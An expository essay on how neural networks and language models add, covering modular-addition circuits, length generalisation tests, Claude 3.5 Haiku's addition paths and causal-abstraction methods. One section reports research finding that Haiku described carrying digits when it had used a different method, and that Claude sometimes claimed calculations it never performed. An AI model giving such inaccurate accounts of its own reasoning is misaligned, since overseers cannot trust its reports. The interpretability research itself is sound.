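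Nanda and colleagues then tested the formula for the scores. With one adjustable coefficient for each of the five frequencies, it accounts for 95% of the variation in the about 1.44 million scores that the network produces over all pairs and candidates. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on the test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The 5% that the formula leaves out therefore seems to be mostly noise that the network doesn't need to get its answers right. They also found the intermediate results in the network. Particular combinations of the units' activations closely followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), with a fit of between 93% and 98%.

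A good fit could still describe something the network computes but doesn't use, as with a probe, so the researchers removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten combinations of activations that represent the cosines and sines of the sum raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Each frequency contributes to every sum, including sums with no number in common, so it is the kind of shared cause that Evans's test is meant to detect.

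Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same procedure, but each used three or four frequencies, and these differed between networks. All five networks therefore add by combining angles, but a claim such as "it uses frequency 14" is about a particular network.

Nanda and colleagues say they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. That seems fair for the algorithm, but they didn't account for every part of the network equally well. In 433 of the 512 units, a simple expression in a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those units with the expressions raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. They didn't replace the other 79 units, so the test gives little evidence about what those units do.

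### A rule hidden behind memorised answers

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five key frequencies, they examined earlier stages of training. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing the key ones should do little damage to a network that has only memorised. They found roughly this for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and about 9,400 passes, the network's answers to the training pairs depended more and more on the key frequencies, although it did no better on the test pairs. Its answers to the test pairs suddenly improved only after that, as the memorised answers faded.

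The fading was probably due to *weight decay*, a standard addition to training that keeps shrinking the weights. The trigonometric procedure needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of pairs, so weight decay favours the procedure once it works. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never went from memorising to adding unseen pairs correctly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) adopts the hypothesis that memorising and the trigonometric procedure are the only two kinds of mechanism that matter for the loss here.

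Someone who tested the network after 8,000 passes and judged it by its answers would have said that it had memorised its examples and learned no rule, even though most of the mechanism for adding was already in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that hampers the general algorithm, which resembles Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Nanda and colleagues could remove this interference by keeping only the five frequencies, and doing so improved accuracy during training. The defenders of the past-tense network had no such independent evidence that interference explained "membled". At 8,000 passes, "it memorised the sums" and "it is learning to add" were both true, each of a different part of what the network was doing.

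### A table with no untested entries

The network can take in only the numbers from 0 to 112, because it has no embedding for any other. A researcher can therefore check all 12,769 pairs and rule out every rival rule like quus. Kripke's point about finite dispositions doesn't apply here, because addition modulo 113, unlike ordinary addition, has no larger numbers on which a rival rule could differ.

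His point about mistakes still has some force. If a network got three entries wrong, we would have to decide whether it was adding badly or following a slightly different rule. Knowing the procedure would help. If noise had raised the score for 104 above the score for 7, the error would look like interference with the addition of angles. If a few units responded only to that pair of inputs and changed its answer, it would be more natural to say that the network had learned an exception.

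Checking every answer cannot establish which procedure the network uses. It could store the whole table, add in the ordinary way and subtract 113 when necessary, or combine angles. The answers would be identical, just as Quine's two English grammars allow the same sentences. The scores the network gives to wrong answers, however, are evidence about its procedure. For 50 + 70, the formula gives 104 a much better score than 8, though 8 is only one away from the correct answer, 7. We would not expect this of a network that estimated the total along an ordinary number line.

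Researchers may also miss a simple rule because they analyze a network in the wrong terms. Earlier research suggested that networks trained on *multiplication* modulo a prime used nearly all the frequencies, which made their procedure look different and much harder to interpret. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was a result of using the Fourier transform that suits addition. Multiplying powers of a number means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. If we list the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the multiplication networks turn out to use only a few frequencies and to multiply by adding angles.

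Suppose a network adds modulo 112, and we relabel each input and output k as g^k modulo 113, where g is a primitive root of 113. With the same weights, the network now multiplies the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. We can tell from its internal structure that it combines positions on a circle. Whether that counts as adding or multiplying depends on which number each input stands for, and the people who made the training data decided that.

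### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found evidence that transformers that learn this task don't all combine angles in the same way. They called the procedure above the *Clock* and described another, the *Pizza*, which also places the numbers on circles but averages the two points instead of using multiplication to work out the angle of the sum.

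On a clock face, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 12 + 4 all make 4. In each pair, the point halfway between the two numbers is on the line from the centre to 2 o'clock. The pair 7 + 9 also makes 4, and its halfway point is on the same line extended beyond the centre, towards 8 o'clock. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from which line the halfway point is closest to. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

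The weakness of this method is that opposite numbers all have the same halfway point. The centre is halfway between 1 and 7, and also halfway between 2 and 8, but the first pair makes 8 and the second makes 10. The formula for the scores reflects this:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance from the centre of the circle to the point halfway between a and b. It is 1 when a and b are equal and falls to zero when they are opposite. On a circle with an odd number of points, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs with weak scores on one can get stronger scores on another.

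Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had normal attention, and the other had attention fixed to weight the two numbers equally. They expected this difference to matter because the Clock algorithm multiplies cosines and sines, and attention makes multiplication easy by letting one number control how much of the other gets through. The Pizza algorithm only needs averages and absolute values, which ordinary units can easily compute.

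With only one circle kept in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network was right on only 32.8% of pairs and always wrong at certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it was right on 91.4% of pairs, while the network with normal attention was right on 100%. With a single circle, the normal-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b.

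The failures at particular differences are probably better evidence than the fit. For addition modulo 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) constructed scores that followed each formula exactly and found that each formula explained 81% of the variation in the other's scores. A formula may therefore fit well even if the network uses a different procedure. Nanda and colleagues reported a higher figure, 95%, but nobody had a rival formula to compare at the time.

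Zhong and colleagues also trained networks in which attention was only partly fixed. As they allowed more normal attention, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more of it to switch. Some seemed to use both procedures, on different circles. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers on circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze later. So even detailed findings about one network may not hold for another with nearly the same design.

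### One algorithm or several

Later research has tried to return to a single description of these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares them all to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

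This exact method cannot work for 113, which is prime, but groups of neighbours on a circle can serve a similar purpose. At frequency 14, the neighbours of 7 are 15 and 112. At frequency 35, they are 49 and 78. If one set of units favours 7, 15 and 112 and another favours 7, 49 and 78, 7 is the only number that both favour. Real units favour much larger groups, so the network needs more than two frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of p, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. When p was 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact groups.

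They call this an *abstract algorithm*, a template whose details can be carried out in different ways. They accept that a network might find its groups by Clock or by Pizza. Their claim is compatible with that of Zhong and colleagues because two networks can follow the same plan but use different methods for one of its steps. Whether two networks learned "the same rule" therefore depends on how much detail the rule includes.

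The same group's next paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), does contradict Zhong and colleagues. The researchers argue that networks with normal and with fixed attention use the same procedure, and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise in practice. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published and examined the inputs to the units' simple function. If the attention layer had already computed the angle of the sum, all pairs with the same sum should be at the same point on a circle. Instead, the pairs filled a disc in both networks, as they would if the network had averaged the two inputs in each pair. The units of hundreds of newly trained networks showed very similar patterns whether attention was normal or fixed.

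On this view, the multiplication happens later, in the units. Each unit outputs its total if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the total is cos(wa) + cos(wb), cutting off the negative part introduces products of the two cosines, somewhat as squaring a sum does. The products that Nanda and colleagues found in the units' activations could have arisen this way. But they also found that two of the network's four attention heads (parts of the attention layer that work side by side) were multiplying waves of a single frequency. Re-examining two networks trained modulo 59 doesn't rule out that those heads mattered in the network trained modulo 113. A shared disc also doesn't by itself explain why the correct answer's score depended strongly on a − b in one of the published networks and only weakly in the other.

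A researcher could intervene on a trained network with normal attention by fixing the attention at equal proportions. Information about both numbers would still arrive, but the attention layer could no longer multiply. If the network still gave mostly correct answers, its units must have been doing the multiplying. If it failed, that would be evidence for the Clock, although she would have to check that the intervention had not made the signals too weak or too strong for the later layers.

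Research in 2026 mostly supports the broad picture. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes networks in which each unit raises the scores of certain answers according to its own frequency, and a kind of majority vote among the units picks out the right one. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports how the answers a unit supports depend on the inputs it responds to. Roughly, a unit that responds most when a is near 20 and b is near 30 on its circle raises the scores of answers near 50. Neither paper establishes whether attention does any of the multiplying, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* still sorts its networks into Clocks and Pizzas using a 2023 measure.

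Researchers largely agree that the networks whose embeddings form circles use a few frequencies and combine them to single out the correct sum. They disagree about how those networks get from two angles to one, and Zhong and colleagues' other networks, which lack circles, fit less easily into any of these accounts. It is also unclear how far a shared algorithm would extend beyond networks trained only on this task, since *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that the language model Llama adds clock hours using ordinary base-10 addition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that showing circles can represent modular addition doesn't explain why training finds them, and it tries to derive the frequencies from statistics of the training examples. If that succeeds, researchers might be able to predict the rule a network will learn before training it, which would give them something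 like the theory of children's initial state that Chomsky relied on.

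## A language model that adds two numbers

Unlike the network that adds modulo 113, a language model can receive numbers of any length. It also learns to add only as a by-product of learning to predict the next *token* (a word, part of a word or short string of digits) in a huge body of text. There are always longer sums that nobody has tried, so even when a language model correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59, Kripke's sceptic can still suggest that it follows the rule for quus rather than the rule for addition.

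### Sums longer than those in training

Niyar Barman, Omar Naim and Nicholas Asher take up the sceptic's challenge in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They compare a model's training examples with a person's past sums. They argue that a good score on some new sums only adds to the finite list of examples, so it cannot establish that the model has the rule. They predict that a model that has the rule should also add longer numbers correctly, or at worst become less accurate gradually, because extra digits lengthen a sum without changing the rule.

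To test this, they trained six open models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 50,000 sums each, then tested them on longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows the three models trained on the longest numbers.

| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
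| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, number codes | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number codes | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, number codes | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

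The number codes and column labels were attempts to fix the collapse. A number code gives the model a direct representation of each number's value alongside its text, and the accompanying training rewards internal states that encode things such as carrying. Column labels mark which digits belong in the same column but don't show how to carry. Both methods extended the range of numbers the models could add but did not remove the collapse.

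The number codes did change what the models represented. After ordinary training, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's activations only 12.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. With number codes, it could do so 84.8% of the time, yet the model still failed on longer numbers. (The low figure doesn't show that the ordinary model lacked the information. It got most sums within its training range right, so it may have encoded the digit in a form that a simple probe cannot read.)

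Barman, Naim and Asher tried two other remedies on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to scan from left to right and switch its verdict to "false" at the first negative number. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. They also trained small transformers to write down the running verdict after every number, but accuracy still collapsed, only at longer lengths.

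### Testing whether a model can use a rule

Scores alone do little to show whether a model has learned a rule, so Barman, Naim and Asher want evaluators to test two abilities that could let a learner derive a general rule from examples. These are *abstraction*, which replaces particular numbers with variables, and *recursion*, which applies a procedure repeatedly to its own output.

To test abstraction, researchers gave ten open models 214 pairs of school maths problems. In one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d. It then has to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

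Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, scored 91.6% and 90.2% when asked to solve the second problem directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas. So models with similar scores on direct solving can differ in how well they form and apply a general formula.

The researchers then enlarged the quantities until the largest had 13 digits, and Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although more than 85% of its formulas were still right. This looks more like trouble with large numbers than with abstraction. Qwen3-32B did only slightly better on the large problems, at 45.3%, when it was given the same values for the variables and did not have to write a formula first.

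Five models also took the recursion test. The prompt gave them a complete procedure for addition: add the last digits and the carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits and repeat. The models had to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with correct steps. At 35 digits its accuracy fell to 39%, while that of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero.

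In its recorded steps, Qwen3-32B removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but its carries were right only about half the time, no better than always writing the same carry. For 55,900 + 40,560, it added a zero to the result at every step, so these steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. The model had a full statement of the rule and wrote out what looked like an application of it, but something other than these steps must have produced the answer.

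### A missing rule or a limit of performance

People make mistakes in long sums too. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that a nine-year-old passes a multiplication test if she can multiply four-digit numbers, without having to multiply a six-digit number by an eight-digit one. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, also got every four-by-four-digit problem right, and it got 69.2% of six-by-eight-digit problems right. Failure on long numbers doesn't show that a rule is absent, because by that standard hardly anyone would know how to multiply. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance allows that someone can know a rule and still make such mistakes but, as with "membled", the claim that they know the rule needs independent evidence.

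The way accuracy falls as sums get longer offers some evidence of whether a model applies the right procedure. If a system applies it with a small, constant chance of slipping at each digit, and gets 90% of five-digit sums right, it should get about 0.9⁷, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B got 39%, which is not far below this, so its errors could be accumulated slips. By the same calculation, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct should have got about 25% right, but it got none right.

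The drop in the table is even steeper. Llama-3.2-1B got 5.6% of sums wrong within its training range. If those errors were occasional slips, its accuracy should have stayed at around 90% with one or two more digits, but it fell to 0.1%. A person who is getting tired doesn't go from adding 15-digit numbers almost perfectly to failing at nearly every 16-digit one.

But the accuracy of a model that has learned a rule for adding could also collapse suddenly if the model can't line up digits in positions it never trained on. Barman, Naim and Asher concede that their tests don't distinguish this failure from the lack of a rule. Alignment seems to be part of the problem, because the column labels raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to 34.2% without providing a procedure for carrying. However, that model had the labels from the start of its arithmetic training, so we can't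 tell whether the unlabelled model had learned a procedure for adding but couldn't apply it, or had never learned one.

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers of a fixed length. It processed the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different positions. If Llama-3.2-1B does something similar, it may have no stream for a 16th digit, which would explain the collapse. It would then be reasonable to say that the model adds numbers of up to 15 digits, but misleading to say that it has the general rule and applies it badly.

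A tired person can add correctly again after a rest without learning anything new. Similarly, changing a model's circumstances can improve its answers without changing its weights. Qwen3-32B got 26% of 35-digit sums right when asked only for the answer, and 39% when the prompt included the recursive procedure. So some of its failures when asked only for the answer were not due to a lack of ability. Perhaps copying out the numbers with one digit fewer each time helped it keep its place, even though the rest of its written work was wrong. The procedure rarely helped the other models.

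Failure on longer numbers is good evidence against a general rule when accuracy drops suddenly and changing the prompt doesn't fix it, but weak evidence when accuracy declines slowly. Tests of abstraction and recursion cannot solve Kripke's problem either, but they are better than accuracy scores alone because they provide some evidence about how the model gets its answers.

Barman, Naim and Asher present this as a problem for the view that meaning is use, which they think language models put into practice. They overstate the connection with Wittgenstein. Grindrod (2024) notes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that Wittgenstein's "use" included both the words and what people do when they speak, and that a body of text records only the words.

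The results also don't carry over directly to the strongest current models. The largest model tested had about 70 billion weights, and none was at the frontier in 2026. The researchers turned off the Qwen3 models' mode for reasoning at length before answering, and no model could run code or use a calculator. The failures also don't show a fixed limit of transformers. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* reports that Yuntian Deng trained GPT-2, a much weaker model than o1-mini, to do the intermediate steps of multiplication internally, and that it became almost perfect at the task that was hard for o1-mini.

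A model with a calculator would probably get long sums right, but then the rule is in the calculator's program. The model only has to recognise that the question calls for addition and copy the numbers correctly. We could say that the model and the calculator together add, but that leaves open what the model does alone.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, when it does a short sum. Using a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of Haiku. This network's components, called *features*, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers traced which features raised or lowered the activity of which others,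 then tested the resulting hypotheses by intervening on Haiku itself.

For 36 + 59, they found two paths working in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 contributes to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to one for sums ending in 5.

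The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be off by up to four in either direction and the answer will still be right, because the last digit corrects it. Haiku seems to get the 9 in 95 from the rough estimate, rather than by carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 into the tens column as children learn to do at school.

The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like an entry in a memorised table, much as most people remember that 6 + 9 is 15. But Haiku doesn't store a separate entry for every sum, since the feature for 6 and 9 is active in very different texts. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the year should be 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

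This is the kind of shared cause that Evans and Davies wanted. It carries the relevant information, the last digits of two numbers, and changing it changes the answer accordingly. Haiku therefore resembles Evans's composer more than his memoriser, although the pieces it combines are memorised. Haiku can also use a result without outputting it. Given (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but they also activate later features that use the 9 to compute 27.

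Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. They say that even in these examples they capture only a small part of what the model does. They have good evidence that the two paths exist and affect the answer, but much less evidence that nothing else affects it.

### Many small rules or a turning dial

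Two other groups reached seemingly opposite conclusions about how open models add. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that such models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each help a little. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B. In that model, about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the arithmetic. When they plotted each unit's activation against the numbers in the question, many showed clear patterns. One unit active for 226 − 68, for example, responds whenever the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. The model gives the right answer, 158, because many of these units raise its score.

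Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important units into recognisable types of heuristic. To check that these mattered, they disabled one type at a time. Accuracy on the questions that type should help with fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other questions. Questions the model got wrong matched more heuristic units on average than those it got right, but the units pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct answer. These errors look more like noise disrupting a workable method than like exceptions the model had learned.

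In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that models add by combining angles, much as the small transformers do with trigonometric identities. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent each number by its position along a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this arrangement a generalised helix, because a circle combined with a line makes a helix.

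On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, they add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. So the first circle gives the last digit of the sum, and the second, with the line, gives its approximate size. This closely resembles the two paths in Haiku, though nobody has shown that Haiku's features come from such a helix.

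Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran a model on one sum, replaced its activations for the first number with the helix formula's values for a different number, and measured how much the new correct answer's score rose. In GPT-J, the formula had about 86% of the effect of patching in the real activations, while a smooth curve without circles had about 37%. They also found that GPT-J's layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, which later layers turn into an answer.

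They suspect that GPT-J uses trigonometric identities to get from the helices for 36 and 59 to the helix for 95, but they could not isolate that calculation. They also allow that combining angles may be only one of several methods the models use. They therefore have strong evidence about how GPT-J represents the numbers and the sum, but weaker evidence that it adds them by combining angles.

Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic when we look at it alone, but it could also be one of many units that together read a position on a circle. We can also describe the small transformers for modular addition either as units that each contribute to the answer or as one trigonometric formula.

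Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features, but call this a partial view because other kinds of heuristic also contribute. The disagreement is about how much of the model's behaviour one compact formula can explain. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important units with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of the accuracy it had with the real inputs to those units. The formula therefore explains most of what these units do. The remainder might be noise, or it might include heuristics unrelated to circles.

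Mixtures like this may be normal in language models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that simple heuristics and more general mechanisms coexist in one model, so we should ask which of them a model uses for a given task. For two-digit sums, the evidence supports the claim that these models add, in the sense that they combine information about the two numbers in ways that usually produce the sum. It doesn't support the claim that they carry digits, or that they have one procedure that would work for numbers of any length.

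### The model's own explanation

After Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with the rough estimate and the last digit computed on separate paths. The method Haiku described is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but Haiku had apparently used a different one.

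Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a plausible explanation. The model learned how to explain sums from texts in which people describe carrying the 1. But training adjusted its weights to produce correct sums directly, and did not require the resulting method to match those explanations.

Haiku passes Quine's test because it can state the rule about carrying, but that rule apparently did not guide its addition, and its explanation left out the method that did. A model's ability to recite a rule is therefore poor evidence that it follows the rule, and better evidence that the rule was common in the training text.

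Self-reports are sometimes accurate. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its working, and they found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. The written working looked convincing in both cases, so the researchers needed the internal evidence to tell which report was accurate.

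A model reads its own earlier output as it continues, so a carry it writes down can help produce the answer, not just report how the model got it. The same is true of a pupil working on paper. Qwen3-32B's record of 55,900 + 40,560 shows that we can't assume the model uses what it writes. A researcher can test this by changing a carry in the written working and letting the model continue. If the answer changes to match, the model was using the carry. Haiku's explanation could not have affected its answer, because Haiku answered 95 before writing the explanation.

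## A tiny network with many correct explanations

Researchers can explain only a small part of what happens inside Haiku, but even a complete view of a network may not settle which procedure it uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with only a handful of units to compute simple logical functions and searched them exhaustively for explanations. In one network with six units between its inputs and its output, they found more than 45,000 explanations that passed standard tests.

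That network computes *exclusive-or*, or XOR. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. All four possible inputs can be checked, which rules out a quus-like function, but there are several ways to compute XOR. One is to compute OR (whether at least one input is 1) and AND (whether both are), then output 1 if OR is true and AND is false. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true.

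### Testing an explanation by swapping values

A network small enough to run by hand shows how researchers use patching to test such explanations. Its first unit adds the two inputs. Its second unit adds them, subtracts 1, and gives zero if the result is negative. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
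|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we think the first unit represents OR (0 means no, 1 or 2 means yes) and the second represents AND. To test the claim about AND, we run the network on 0 and 1 and record the second unit's value, which is 0. We then run it on 1 and 1, but set the second unit to that recorded 0. Under the algorithm, the output should change from 0 to 1, because OR is still true and AND is now false. The network gives 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1, so the prediction is correct.

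A swap can also count against an explanation. Suppose someone claims that the second unit represents "the second input but not the first". If they were right, putting the unit's value from the run on 0 and 1 into a run on 0 and 0 would change the output to 1. But the unit's value is 0 in both runs, so the output stays the same and the claim is wrong.

With four inputs, there are sixteen ways to pair a run with a source for the swapped value. The OR-and-AND explanation passes all sixteen swaps for each unit. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network, under a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, if intervening on the network always has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Researchers usually test this with swaps and report the share that come out as predicted.

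*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes that this relation is what it takes for a system to *implement* an algorithm. That would make the relation a candidate for the constitutive ground of an attribution, much like Davies's mirror constraint.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues mostly studied networks with two inputs, two layers of three units and one output. They searched for explanations in two ways.

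The first approach began with the network. They listed its *circuits*, meaning parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output. For each circuit, they deleted everything outside it and kept the circuit if it still gave every answer correctly. They then tried to interpret each remaining unit as a logic gate by setting a threshold between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. An interpretation passed if each unit's value followed from the values of the units feeding into it.

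The second way was to start with an algorithm and look for units that could represent its intermediate values. A mapping counted only if every swap came out as the algorithm predicted.

In the main example, 85 circuits passed, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. The second search covered only two algorithms. Both passed, with 159 acceptable mappings in total.

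When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. The interpretation counts are, if anything, too low, because the search excluded the largest circuits and any gate spread over several units.

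Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. This gives some hope that large models, which have to use the same units for many purposes, will also have fewer explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 acceptable circuits in its last few layers alone.

### How much the explanations disagree

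These totals probably exaggerate the problem. Some of the 85 circuits are presumably other circuits on the list with an added connection that makes no difference. The 45,543 interpretations also passed a weaker test than the mappings did, because nobody checked them with swaps.

Many of these explanations also seem to result from requiring each unit to represent either 0 or 1. Méloux and colleagues list some explanations of another XOR network, in which one unit's activation falls as more inputs are 1. If we treat activations above −0.003 as 1 and the rest as 0, the unit represents "not both", because its activation is above that threshold unless both inputs are 1. If we use 0.321 instead, it represents "neither", because its activation is above that threshold only when both inputs are 0. Both interpretations are accurate, but if we let the unit have three values, we could say that it counts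 how many inputs are 1.

The mappings that passed the swap test have more in common. In the same network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them had mappings that passed, twelve in all. All twelve assign AND, or its negation, to the same unit, and OR, or its negation, to one or both of two other units. Two of the formulas amount to "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which are logically equivalent, so it would be odd to treat them as rival theories of the network.

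The mappings still differ over which unit represents OR and whether the second layer computes a further intermediate value. This would matter to someone who wanted to disable the OR, because she would need to know whether disabling one unit was enough. The evidence therefore supports saying that this network computes XOR from something like OR and AND, but it doesn't establish exactly where it does so.

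### When the mapping does the work

In these examples, each variable had its own unit or units, which is rare in larger networks. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier trained a network on *hierarchical equality*, a task with two pairs of objects where the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One way to solve it is to check each pair and then compare the two results. The researchers could not find this algorithm by looking at individual units or groups of units, but they found it after *rotating* the activations, which means using combinations such as the sum and difference of two units instead of individual units.

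Unlike a rotation, which seems harmless, a more complicated mapping can supply part of the computation itself. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two internal parts. One part checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses its result. The other computes the final answer from all four objects in one step and sends it to the output. This circuit does not seem to check the pairs and then compare the results.

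We can still find that algorithm in it with a suitable mapping. Let the first part represent whether the first pair matches, and let *agreement between the two parts* represent whether the second pair matches. If the first pair matches and the second doesn't, the first part is yes, the second part is no, and the output is no.

Now we swap in a "no" for the first pair. The algorithm predicts that the output will become "yes", since neither pair now matches. To keep the second pair at "no", the two parts must differ, so the mapping changes the first part to "no" and the second part to "yes". The output becomes "yes", as predicted, but only because the mapping calculated the answer and wrote it into the second part. If we had replaced only the first part's value, the output would have stayed the same.

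Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose a network solves a task, and we choose any algorithm that also solves it. If there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, some mapping will pass every swap. The proof makes a few other assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
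- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Every output can result from some setting of each layer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, the mapping can determine which input the network received, run the algorithm itself, and set activations that lead to the required output. The theorem implies that a network that adds can be mapped to any procedure for adding that fits inside it. This doesn't extend to procedures for multiplying, because the network and the algorithm must give the same answers.

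Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. The researchers trained a second network to serve as the mapping. With it, more than 80% of swaps came out as predicted in hierarchical equality networks whose weights were still random.

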